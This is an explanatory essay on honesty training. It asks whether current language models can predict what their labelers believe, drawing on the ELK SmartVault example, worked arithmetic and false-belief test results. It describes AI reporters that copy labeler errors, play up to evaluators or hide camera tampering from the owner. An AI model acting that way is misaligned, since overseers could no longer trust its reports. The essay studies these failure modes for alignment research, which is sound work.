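# Can current language models already predict what people believe? The evidence and what it means for honesty training

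## How honesty training can teach a model to say what people would believe

Honesty training is meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system report what it has worked out about the world, including things that the people asking could not have found out themselves. In much of this training, people answer questions or rate the system's answers, and developers adjust the system until its output matches those judgments. These people are called *labelers*. Labelers can only pass on what they believe, and some of it is false. A system trained on their judgments might learn to give its own best answer, or it might learn to predict what the labeler would say. As long as the labelers are right, nobody can tell from the answers which it has learned.

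To predict the labeler, a model needs a separate skill, *human-belief prediction*, the ability to work out what a given person believes, including where that person is wrong. People discussing honesty training often assume that current language models have this ability.

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the network's errors. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the network learns to predict how documents continue, using billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *fine-tuning on human feedback*, developers train the network further by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not. The network's *activations* are the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that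 researchers train to read a property off the activations, such as whether a statement is true. *Steering* means changing the activations along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes work in which steering along a direction linked to sarcastic people in the training text made an AI assistant sarcastic.

### The SmartVault

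The standard illustration of the problem is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so the AI does. The AI relies on a *predictor*, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to predict those judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would be judged good.

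A sequence of actions too complicated for anyone to follow might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera, so that the footage looks good even though the diamond is gone. In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Alexander, 2022), a retelling for lay readers, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage in such a case must have registered the tampering somewhere in its computation, because the camera no longer shows the room. This is all Christiano and colleagues mean when they write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering.

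They therefore consider questioning the predictor through a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault. Its plans are simple and any sensor tampering is obvious, so human labelers can answer with confidence. They hope that a reporter that answers correctly in these cases will still do so when no one can understand the plans.

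Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on the easy cases. To make the difference between them precise, they suppose that the predictor and the labeler each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by probabilities. The labeler's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

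The *direct translator* uses the values the predictor has already computed. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the labeler's categories the diamond's location falls under. The *human simulator* runs the labeler's reasoning on only the video and the list of actions, which are all a labeler would see. The direct translator thus fills in the labeler's variables with what a person *should* believe, while the human simulator fills them in with what a person *would* believe after seeing the evidence.

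Suppose someone asks both reporters whether the diamond is still in the room.

| | Easy case: a thief carries the diamond out in full view | Tampered case: a photograph covers the lens and the thief leaves with the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | An empty pedestal | A diamond on its pedestal |
| Predictor's internal result | The diamond is gone | The diamond is gone |
| Labeler's belief | The diamond is gone | The diamond is safe |
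| Direct translator's answer | No | No |
| Human simulator's answer | No | Yes |

The human simulator reports tampering only where a person would have noticed it, so an owner who relies on its answers gains nothing by asking. The search for plans that look good still favors the ones that fool people.

### Why the labels do not settle it

On the easy cases the two reporters give identical answers, so they fit the labels equally well. If a labeler makes even one mistake, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. Alexander makes the same point with questions about superstitions. Someone trains a model on a long list of true answers ("nothing happens when you break a mirror") but accidentally marks one answer wrongly. The whole list then fits the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" but not the rule "tell the truth".

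One obvious fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. Christiano and colleagues imagine one person running the vault and trying to fool a second person who watches the footage. The operator knows what really happened and writes the labels, so a reporter that predicts the watcher's beliefs now gets some of the training questions wrong. But a reporter that simulates a better-informed human can still match the operator's labels. It checks the footage for every trick a human operator could have thought of, using only human concepts, so it would miss an attack that relied on some fact about transistors that no person understands. The fix changes whose beliefs the reporter has to predict and makes the prediction harder. That may help a good deal in practice, but a good enough predictor of people would still match every label.

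Later papers apply this distinction beyond the vault example. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, use it to describe language models whose internal features track the truth while their outputs fit what an evaluator can observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state it mathematically and rename the human simulator an "evaluation simulator", since the judge need not be a person. In their example, which is closer to ordinary practice than guarding a diamond, a model learns from an engineer's labels to mark code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned either to detect correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and the two give different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

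Friedl and colleagues prove that training with correct labels does not guarantee an honest model. If a training method does not favour one fully capable system over another, and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data, the method may produce the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator already makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable system is the evaluation simulator. A fully capable system chooses the best policy under every possible change of circumstances. No existing model does this, so the theorems do not establish what training does to real models.

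### The earlier version of the worry

Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, described the problem in more general terms a few months before the SmartVault report. He imagines training one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about what is going on. The question-answering training uses only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, its owner would want to know about the merger and what led the AI to expect it.

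An AI that follows the *intended policy* answers honestly to the best of its ability. An AI that follows the *instrumental policy* gives whatever answers score well in training, most simply by predicting how a human would answer. The human simulator is one case of the instrumental policy. If developers replaced "match the human's answer" with another scoring rule, an AI could learn to game that rule instead.

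Christiano gives two reasons why training might favor the instrumental policy over an honest one. First, if labelers make predictable mistakes, an AI that anticipates them scores better than an honest one. Second, predicting human answers is a natural thing to learn, Christiano writes, "especially if the AI is doing a task that already requires predicting humans". Such an AI can reuse its ability to predict people, but it might have to learn separately how to put its own conclusions into words.

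In the vault example, tracking robbers and locks may not require much knowledge of how the owner thinks, so a human simulator would have to add a model of human reasoning to what the predictor already contains. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complicated reporters for this reason. They conclude that the penalty helps only while translation is simpler than simulating a human, and that translation could become the harder of the two if the predictor is large and alien enough. If an AI already models people well, a human simulator can reuse that model and adds little complexity.

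One could try to keep the AI ignorant of people. Christiano (2021) grants in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* that an AI with no information about humans would have no model of them to reuse, but expects some information to reach the AI anyway. Things that people have made reveal something about how people think, and Christiano thinks the training answers reveal enough to infer how the labelers see the world. If that is right, a model could start honesty training with little ability to predict its labelers and acquire that ability during training.

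### Why this is a question about today's models

A language model can hardly be kept ignorant of people, because pretraining consists largely of predicting what people wrote. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had gone through only pretraining. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that producing this text requires modeling what Linda and David each believe and want, as well as the story's implied author. Language models therefore do the kind of task that Christiano singled out. The SmartVault report itself notes that as language models become harder to understand, it will be less and less clear whether their words express their own beliefs or just predict what a human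 would say.

Christiano and colleagues assume that models can predict their labelers, but it does not follow that current models can. Their method is to look for any logically and physically possible scenario, however unlikely, in which a training strategy fails, and to reject the strategy if they find one. This is a reasonable way to look for strategies that will hold up as AI improves, but it provides no evidence about any particular model. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano (2021) expects the instrumental policy to become a severe problem eventually but does not think it will come up for systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

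Models have improved enormously since then, and how to read experiments on honesty depends partly on whether that verdict still holds. In an experiment Christiano proposed in the same post, researchers would train a model to answer questions in English about the grammar and word meanings of French sentences, then ask it about their tone, which it had never had to explain. Bilingual speakers would check whether it reported what it had picked up. Christiano wrote that if existing systems passed such tests, the instrumental policy would look like the main remaining reason for pessimism. A pass would count for much more if the model could predict what its labelers would believe. Otherwise it would be only mildly reassuring, because the model could not have used the dishonest policy. How accurate the predictions would have to be depends on what the labelers get wrong.

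### Whose beliefs

Researchers have tested in many ways whether models track what people believe, but they haven't always studied the people who matter for honesty training.

Linda is a *character in a text*, and the model can read the whole story, which states or implies what she knows and does not know. A *user* is the person typing to the model. The model has less evidence about what a user believes, perhaps a stated opinion or only a choice of words that hints at the user's age or education. The *labeler* often does not appear in the conversation. A model can learn about labelers from the pattern of their judgments over many training examples, and it can draw on general knowledge of what people tend to get wrong.

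One person can fill two of these roles, as when a company trains a model on its users' ratings. But an arithmetic experiment by Harris and colleagues separates the user from the evaluator. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model has to judge whether it is correct. The reward depends on how suggestible the evaluator is, which the prompt can describe. With the most suggestible evaluator, calling a wrong answer correct earns 1.5 points and rejecting it earns 1. With the least suggestible evaluator used in training, calling it correct earns only 0.5, so rejecting it earns more even though the user's belief is the same.

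The labeler's beliefs are the ones that matter for honesty training. A model might perfectly track what Linda doesn't know, which the story states outright, and still be unable to predict which bugs the engineer labeling its code tends to miss.

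## What predicting labelers' beliefs requires

Suppose an engineer reads a program, runs its tests, sees them all pass and labels the code correct. The program has a bug that none of the tests reach. To predict that label, a model needs five things.

1. *Evidence.* It knows what the engineer looked at, here the code and the test results.
2. *Person.* It knows what sort of engineer this is, for example how experienced, how rushed and how trusting of tests.
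3. *Inference.* It can work out what this engineer would conclude from that evidence.
4. *Error.* It can do so when the conclusion is wrong, which means telling the bugs this engineer misses from the ones this engineer catches.
5. *Access.* The prediction reaches the part of the model that produces the answer.

An experiment can test some of what predicting labelers' beliefs requires and provide the rest in the prompt. For example, the prompt might include a story that states who was in the room, which gives the model the evidence each character had, or a description of the person whose beliefs it has to predict. A model that does well in such an experiment might still be unable to find out those things for itself.

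Predicting a labeler's beliefs requires knowing which evidence the labeler could interpret, as well as what was on the screen. Friedl and colleagues divide the facts of a situation into those a given party observes and those that are *latent*, or hidden, for that party. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. In another of their examples, a drone sends its operator camera pictures and readings from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The operator receives all the drone's data but cannot interpret the LiDAR readings, so the drone may estimate the size and shape of nearby objects much more accurately. To predict the operator's beliefs about those objects, a model would have to ignore what the readings imply, even though the operator has them.

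People also draw wrong conclusions because they have false ideas about how things work. Friedl and colleagues mostly leave this out. They assume in their formula for feedback that the evaluator has the correct model of the world and makes mistakes only for lack of information, which they admit is overly optimistic. A model of real labelers also has to include their false ideas.

Knowing the right answer helps a model predict a wrong one. Someone who drives to a town at 30 km/h and back at 60 averages 40, because the slow leg takes twice as long, but a student might average the two speeds and say 45. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulating learners, uses this mistake to argue that a model must know both the correct method and where the learner departs from it. But knowing the right answer can also make that prediction harder. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026),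 a model playing a student with an assigned misconception corrected itself after feedback about a different misconception, apparently by solving the problem afresh. More capable models made this kind of correction more often.

Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people if developers train the two together. This might not happen, because a network's activations can contain information that has no effect on its answers. Christiano and colleagues also say that blocking the reuse would not rule out a human simulator, because the reporter could learn its own model of people, and that might still be simpler than translating.

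### How much accuracy is enough

A reporter can gain from predicting its labelers long before it predicts them well. The following calculation uses invented numbers, purely as an illustration.

Labelers answer yes/no questions and get a fraction *e* of them wrong. A reporter that always tells the truth matches 1 − *e* of the labels. A second reporter tells the truth except on a fraction *f* of the questions, where it suspects that the labeler is wrong and gives the false answer. If a share *p* of these suspicions are right, it gains *fp* in agreement and loses *f*(1 − *p*). Its agreement with the labels is therefore

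1 − *e* + *f*(2*p* − 1),

which beats the truthful reporter whenever more than half of the suspicions are right.

Suppose labelers get 10 of every 100 questions wrong (*e* = 0.10). The second reporter suspects an error on 5 questions (*f* = 0.05) and is right about 4 of them (*p* = 0.8). It gains 4 matches and loses 1, so agreement rises from 90% to 93%, even though it missed 6 of the 10 errors.

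Training often scores the probabilities a model assigns and not just its top answer. A common score is *log loss*, the average of log₂(1/*q*), where *q* is the probability that the reporter gave to the label the labeler actually chose. Lower is better. Assume that both reporters are calibrated, meaning that labels they give a 90% chance turn up 90% of the time. The truthful reporter puts 90% on the true answer every time and scores

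0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits per label.

The second reporter puts 80% on the false answer for the 5 questions it flags as likely labeler errors. The labelers make 6 errors on the other 95, so it puts 89/95, or about 94%, on the true answer for those. Its average loss is about 0.359 bits, nearly a quarter lower than the first reporter's.

With log loss, the reporter can benefit even from suspicions that are usually wrong. If only 30% of the suspected questions were real errors, the loss would fall slightly, to about 0.457, because the reporter could lower its confidence on those questions. It would still assign the true answer a higher probability than the false one. It scores best by favoring the false answer only when its suspicions are right more than half the time.

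A simulator that makes no use of the truth has a much harder task. It must reproduce the labelers' correct answers as well as their errors, and it beats the truthful reporter only if it matches more than 90% of all labels. With real models, that threshold would be somewhat lower, because even an honest reporter would make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues distinguish *truthfulness*, saying what is true, from *honesty*, saying what one thinks most probable. An honest reporter that is wrong on 5% of questions, independently of the labelers, would match only 86% of the labels.

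The errors have to follow some pattern. If they were random, the questions a reporter flagged as likely errors would contain errors at the ordinary rate of 10%, and departing from the truth on 5 questions in 100 would lose it a net four matches on average. But the pattern can be crude. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a shift in a model's answer toward a view the user has stated or implied, without good evidence for that view. Where labelers reward sycophancy, a model that has learned to agree with the user will reproduce many of their errors, and so greatly reduce its loss, without modeling how they reason.

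Copying labelers' errors lowers the loss, but training runs are finite and don't always find the policy with the lowest loss. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned student models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels produced by smaller models, which stood in for fallible human supervisors. The students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy, 1 − *e*, which is possible only if the students copied some errors. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data.

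Yet larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, though both were trained to match the supervisors' labels. In initial experiments with different kinds of errors, Burns and colleagues also found that students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. A model's ability to predict its supervisor's mistakes thus seems to affect what it learns, and this ability does not simply grow with size.

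### When the labelers make no mistakes

Knowing the labelers' blind spots helps a model predict the labels only if the labels contain errors. If they contain none, any untrue answer fails to match its label, and the direct translator and the human simulator match the labels equally well, as they do on the SmartVault's easy cases.

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on this case because they see several promising ways to reduce labeling errors. Developers could penalize an answer only when a labeler is confident that another answer is better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be wrong, or recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter. Perfect labeling is a strict standard, since producing a billion labels without an error would take an error rate of around one in a billion. But Christiano and colleagues argue that a method that reliably favored the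 direct translator when labels were perfect should also tolerate a few errors.

When a human simulator and a direct translator fit the labels equally well, the result depends on which one training tends to find. One way to influence this is to add a penalty to the loss for some feature that human simulators have and direct translators lack, so that the direct translator has the lower loss.

Complexity is an obvious candidate. A human simulator has to contain the labeler's whole picture of the world, including how its parts are connected, and a procedure for reasoning with it. A direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. The difference in complexity should be even larger for a reporter trained to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is, because the translator would need rules for just a few concepts while the simulator would still need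 most of what the labeler knows.

The simulator's complexity depends only on the labeler, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, finding the people may be easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the rule for finding a person gets longer and longer, but the labeler stays the same. For a large enough predictor, the penalty therefore favors the human simulator. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues already thought it plausible that translation would be quite complex for the networks that existed then.

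"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" works through a precise version in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule based on how many of their neighbors are alive. The predictor keeps track of every cell. The imaginary humans in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To translate the predictor's cells into these objects, a reporter must store the arrangement of cells that makes up each object, so an object with twice as many cells takes twice as much information. To simulate a human, the reporter needs only the rules by which objects behave. The information needed for those rules grows more slowly with object size, so simulation is simpler once the objects are big enough.

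A penalty on computation looks more promising. To answer even one question, a human simulator may have to run through the labeler's reasoning about the whole scene, whereas a translator could look up what the predictor has already worked out. That lookup can also take a lot of computation if the predictor is huge. With ten trillion variables, almost any question might involve checking a great many of them. But the translator may keep an advantage as predictors grow, because it can reuse the predictor's hard inference, while a simulator has to do its own to match the labels.

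That advantage disappears if the training questions are easy. When a fixed amount of human-style reasoning is enough to match every label, simulation again takes a fixed amount of computation, and translation takes more if the predictor is big enough. Harder questions don't necessarily help, because both reporters could be unable to answer them, as with questions about an encrypted message. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen set of questions could reliably make translation take less computation than simulation, and they consider this much more hopeful than the complexity penalty.

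All of this assumes that the simulator has to build its model of the labeler from scratch. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, examines a system that already has a model of humans. To mimic a human, the system only has to look up what the human would say and repeat it. To answer honestly, it also needs a mapping from words to its own conclusions, which takes a lot of extra information. But its model of humans should already contain much of that information, because that model has to represent how people use words. Hubinger finds it very plausible that an honest reporter could reuse enough of this information to make up the difference.

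Even then, honesty would have no advantage over mimicry, and it could still be at a disadvantage for two reasons. The system might model humans in such fine detail, for example as individual neurons, that a reporter couldn't easily extract information about language from the model. Or it might model human reasoning at a higher level, including the usual human mistakes. A reporter that took its use of language from such a model could copy the mistakes too, and would then behave just like the mimic even though it wasn't using the model to predict labels.

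### Partial and general prediction

The arithmetic and the tie require two different levels of ability. *Partial prediction* is knowing enough about labelers' mistakes to match their labels better than a truthful reporter would. The reporter that identified four errors in ten has this ability. *General prediction* is the ability to predict labelers' beliefs across questions and kinds of evidence, including in situations that would mislead the labelers.

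Partial prediction doesn't require most of the five parts. A partial predictor can use a feature that tends to accompany errors, such as very long code or a confident user, without knowing what the labeler saw and thought. General prediction requires the evidence, the person, the inference and the error, in combinations that never appeared in training. If someone tampered with the vault's camera in a new way, a general predictor could predict that the owner would see a diamond and believe it was safe. A partial predictor that had learned only the mistakes in its training labels would have no particular basis for predicting this one.

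Partial and general prediction also lead to different kinds of dishonesty. With partial prediction, training can already reward false answers, but mainly on the kinds of questions labelers have gotten wrong before. Someone who discovers the pattern can test for it and perhaps correct it. Harris and colleagues try something like this by describing the flawed evaluator to the model during training and an ideal evaluator when people use the model. A full human simulator requires general prediction, because it gives false answers wherever a person would be fooled, including by tricks nobody has thought of yet.

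There are therefore three possible answers to whether current models meet the precondition. It is *met* if they can predict labelers' beliefs in general and use those predictions in their answers. It is *met only in part* if they can identify some labeler mistakes well enough to gain from copying them, but do badly when the person or the situation is unfamiliar. It is *not shown* if abilities that don't involve predicting labelers' beliefs explain the experimental results just as well.

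A model can predict many of the labelers' answers just by knowing the subject. If labelers are right 90% of the time, a model that answers every question correctly predicts 90% of their labels and none of their mistakes. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what people believe. Two more informative measures are the share of the labelers' errors that the model predicts and how often it predicts errors they did not make.

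### The argument from pretraining

According to one argument, the precondition must be met because people write down their beliefs, including false ones, so a model that predicts their writing well has to anticipate their mistakes. Pretraining makes models very good at predicting writing. Burns and colleagues give a similar reason why their own results may be too encouraging. Their student models were not pretrained to imitate small language models, whereas future systems will probably be "very good at predicting what humans will think and say". Such systems might imitate human labelers' errors more readily than the students imitated their supervisors' errors.

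The argument makes it likely that language models can predict some human mistakes, especially common ones that people often write about, but it does not establish that they can predict human mistakes in general. Pretraining text seldom shows someone studying a particular piece of evidence, such as camera footage, and then recording a verdict on it, so a model would have to generalize from other kinds of writing. The text also comes from a vast number of people. A model might therefore predict what programmers tend to overlook but be poor at predicting what one tired engineer will overlook.

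A low average error in pretraining also doesn't guarantee that a model predicts false beliefs accurately. Most words in a document don't depend on anyone's false belief, so a model could predict text very well overall while often getting false beliefs wrong. Later training might also make the ability to predict them harder to use, since developers usually reward correct solutions rather than faithful reproductions of people's mistakes. A model could have learned exactly how students misunderstand absolute values and still give the right answer, as the simulated student did.

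## False-belief tests and how well the results hold up

Psychologists have long used *false-belief tests* to see whether children can tell what someone else mistakenly believes, and AI researchers now give the same tests to language models. The correct answer depends on a character's mistaken belief rather than the facts. Children usually begin to pass at about four. Psychologists take passing as a sign of *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute beliefs, aims and knowledge to others and to predict behavior from them. The tests are relevant to honesty training because a human simulator has to work out its labelers' mistaken beliefs in much the same way.

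### One story and a small change

One standard story concerns a bag of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". There is no chocolate inside. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, finds it and reads the label, but she can't see what is in the bag. The model then has to complete three sentences:

- Sam opens the bag, looks inside and sees that it is full of … (popcorn)
- She believes that the bag is full of … (chocolate)
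- She is delighted with her find, because she loves eating … (chocolate)

The first sentence tests whether the model has kept track of the facts. The second requires the model to ignore the popcorn, which Sam doesn't know about, and work out what she would believe from the label alone. The third also requires it to infer from that belief a feeling that makes sense only if Sam holds it.

When the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave this story to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model assigned a probability of 100% to "popcorn" in the first sentence, 99% to "chocolate" in the second and 82% to "chocolate" in the third. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent but kept the label. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the second sentence should end with "popcorn", but GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. In the third sentence,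 it favored "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Together, these answers implied that Sam believed she had found chocolate but was delighted to have found popcorn. An accidental double space in the story was enough to change the third answer to "chocolate".

Other changes to the story also had little effect on GPT-3.5's answer. It still predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate when she could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%).

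Ullman altered a second standard story, in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while John is away. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. Ullman then had both men leave and come back, and asked where Mark thought the cat was. The model gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself. A model could give both answers by following a crude rule such as "people expect things to be where they no longer are".

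### The dispute in 2023 and 2024

The models in this early dispute are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Kosinski concluded in 2023 that the best language models did about as well as nine-year-olds. In a later version of the study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new stories, and GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) compare this to the performance of six-year-olds.

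Ullman argued that a high average score proves little. If a machine gets a hundred simple multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers rather than learned to multiply. By the same reasoning, a few failures on slightly altered stories should count for more than many successes on the standard ones.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with human participants. People and models all scored at or near the maximum on ordinary false-belief stories, including new stories with the same logic. The GPT models did poorly on alterations like Ullman's, but a group of 757 people also failed on half of them.

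Strachan and colleagues also found that a model can make the right inference and still give the wrong answer. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new house and calls the curtains horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether characters like Lisa knew the fact that made their remark offensive, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often replied that the story didn't give enough information. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the character knew. When the researchers instead asked whether the character more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Llama 2 had scored higher than people on the original question, but possibly only because it tended to attribute ignorance to everyone.

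Sclar and colleagues (2024) searched for stories that models would get wrong. Their program, ExploreToM, builds a story one action at a time and tracks what each character believes. For example, Anne and Beth might enter a kitchen, and Beth might salt an apple, leave and text Charles about it. The program can then generate a question about who knows about the salt. On the hardest sets of stories, accuracy was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. Since the program searched for difficult stories, these figures do not measure how often the models would fail on ordinary ones.

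Critics of the tests now make three main objections. Models may recognize familiar stories, they may fail when a detail changes, and they may be able to answer questions about a belief without being able to act on it.

### Familiar stories

Models have probably been trained on the standard stories and a great deal of writing about them. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test. A model that recognizes the test could give the expected answer without working out what anyone believes.

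One remedy is to write new stories and include versions in which the character's belief is true. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, did this with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. In the false-belief versions of one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. In the true-belief versions, David sees her move it. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two places. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each. Every version mentions both places twice, and the order varies, so a model can't succeed just by choosing the place mentioned most often or most recently.

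Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) reliably changed their answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, barely better than guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. In an earlier study, 613 people who each completed one passage were right 82.7% of the time. Model accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The sample included no leading commercial models, so the low scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

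Trott and colleagues also found a way a model could get some of these questions right without following the story. Both models and people were more likely to choose the object's old location when the last sentence was about where David "thinks" the wine is than when it was about where he "looks for" it. Writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false beliefs, so a model could learn this cue from word statistics alone. The choice of verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but whether the character had seen the move affected people much more than it affected any model.

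Some stronger models also tend to expect false beliefs. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results that Kim and colleagues published in 2025 on a reworded collection of moved-object stories. OpenAI's o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions. At its highest reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99.5% on false-belief questions and 28.5% on true-belief questions. GPT-4o did better on true-belief questions, scoring 80.5% on them and 38.5% on false-belief questions. If a reporter expected labelers to be wrong as often as o1-preview expected characters to be wrong, it would predict many errors that the labelers never made.

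Participants completed 82.7% of the passages correctly, so a model that completed all of them correctly would match that share of their answers but predict none of their mistakes. The best model's probabilities accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in people's answers between passages.

New stories can still have a familiar plot, so some researchers have replaced the stories with games. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two AI models, each assigned a profession, try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. The instructions tell both players whether each knows the other's profession. As an invented example, suppose one player is a nurse, the other is a pilot and the words are "syringe", "cockpit", "uniform" and "water". If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is "uniform", which relates to both jobs. If the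 nurse knows the pilot's profession but the pilot doesn't know the nurse's, both should choose "cockpit". If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose "water", a common word unrelated to either job.

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models did so only about 20–30% of the time when only one player knew, often because the better-informed player didn't account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Its success is hard to explain by memorization of a story, but it also generated the scenarios, which may have helped it. Because the other models were mostly much smaller, the results don't show whether other companies' best models would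 do as well.

### Small changes

A model that fails the transparent-bag story may be unable to reason about beliefs, or it may just not realize what Sam would see. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find out which by adding one piece of information at a time to 14 stories about transparent containers. GPT-4 got about 20% of its answers right on the original stories. Stating that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Adding that the character looked at the container after reading the label raised accuracy to 40%, and adding that she also recognized what was inside raised it to 90%.

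The researchers checked that GPT-4 was not simply responding to a longer story or to the mention of a mental state. Accuracy was only 27% when the character recognizes what the label says, and 56% when she "visualizes" the contents. GPT-4 could usually work out the character's belief once the story stated what she recognized, but it often failed to infer what someone looking at a transparent container would notice. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful addition, so it probably had other problems.

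Ullman's altered stories have been public since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini, all of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. These models solved nearly all the altered bag stories, including the one with a transparent bag. Claude did worse with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, labels it "nike shoes" and reads the label. Claude answered that Jake now believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

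Two of the older failures persisted, both in the story about a moved object. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the other models got zero. When the characters put the object *on* a container instead of in it, every model got zero. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view when he returned. De Haan and colleagues suggest that people notice the difference because they picture the scene, whereas a model has to work it out from the words in several steps.

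Each alteration had only two stories, so the exact scores mean little. The stories were also given only to models. Strachan and colleagues found that people failed on half of a similar set, so a typical person might not have solved them all.

For honesty training, a model's mistakes on these stories are a problem even though people make mistakes too, unless the model makes the same ones. The remaining failures matter more for general prediction than for partial prediction. In the SmartVault, for instance, a general predictor would have to know which signs of tampering a person would notice in the footage.

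### Answering and acting

A model could describe a false belief correctly and still fail to use that information when it acts. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested this with a game between two teams of two. Players enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. At the end of the turn, one player must name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns a point. Before that, the model can tell another player what is in a container or ask about one, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass without losing any points.

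Suppose the model's teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and an opponent then replaces the apple with a ball. If the teammate has to name the contents of the bag, the model should tell the teammate about the ball. If the teammate saw the swap, the model should pass and save the half point. The best move depends on what the teammate believes, but the model never has to state that belief.

Ackerman tested 28 models, the newest from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 series. Ten people from online AI alignment groups also played, which was enough to show that the game was playable, but Ackerman does not treat them as typical. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. The most recent models matched the human players in judging what others knew, even without written reasoning. With written reasoning,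 the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

For some of the more capable models, Ackerman compared acting on a story with answering questions about it, and with acting on an explicit list of what each player knew. The models had to respond without written reasoning. Their average accuracy was:

| What the model has to judge | Acting on the story | Answering a question about the story | Acting on an explicit list |
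|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a teammate knows the contents | 89% | 95% | 98% |
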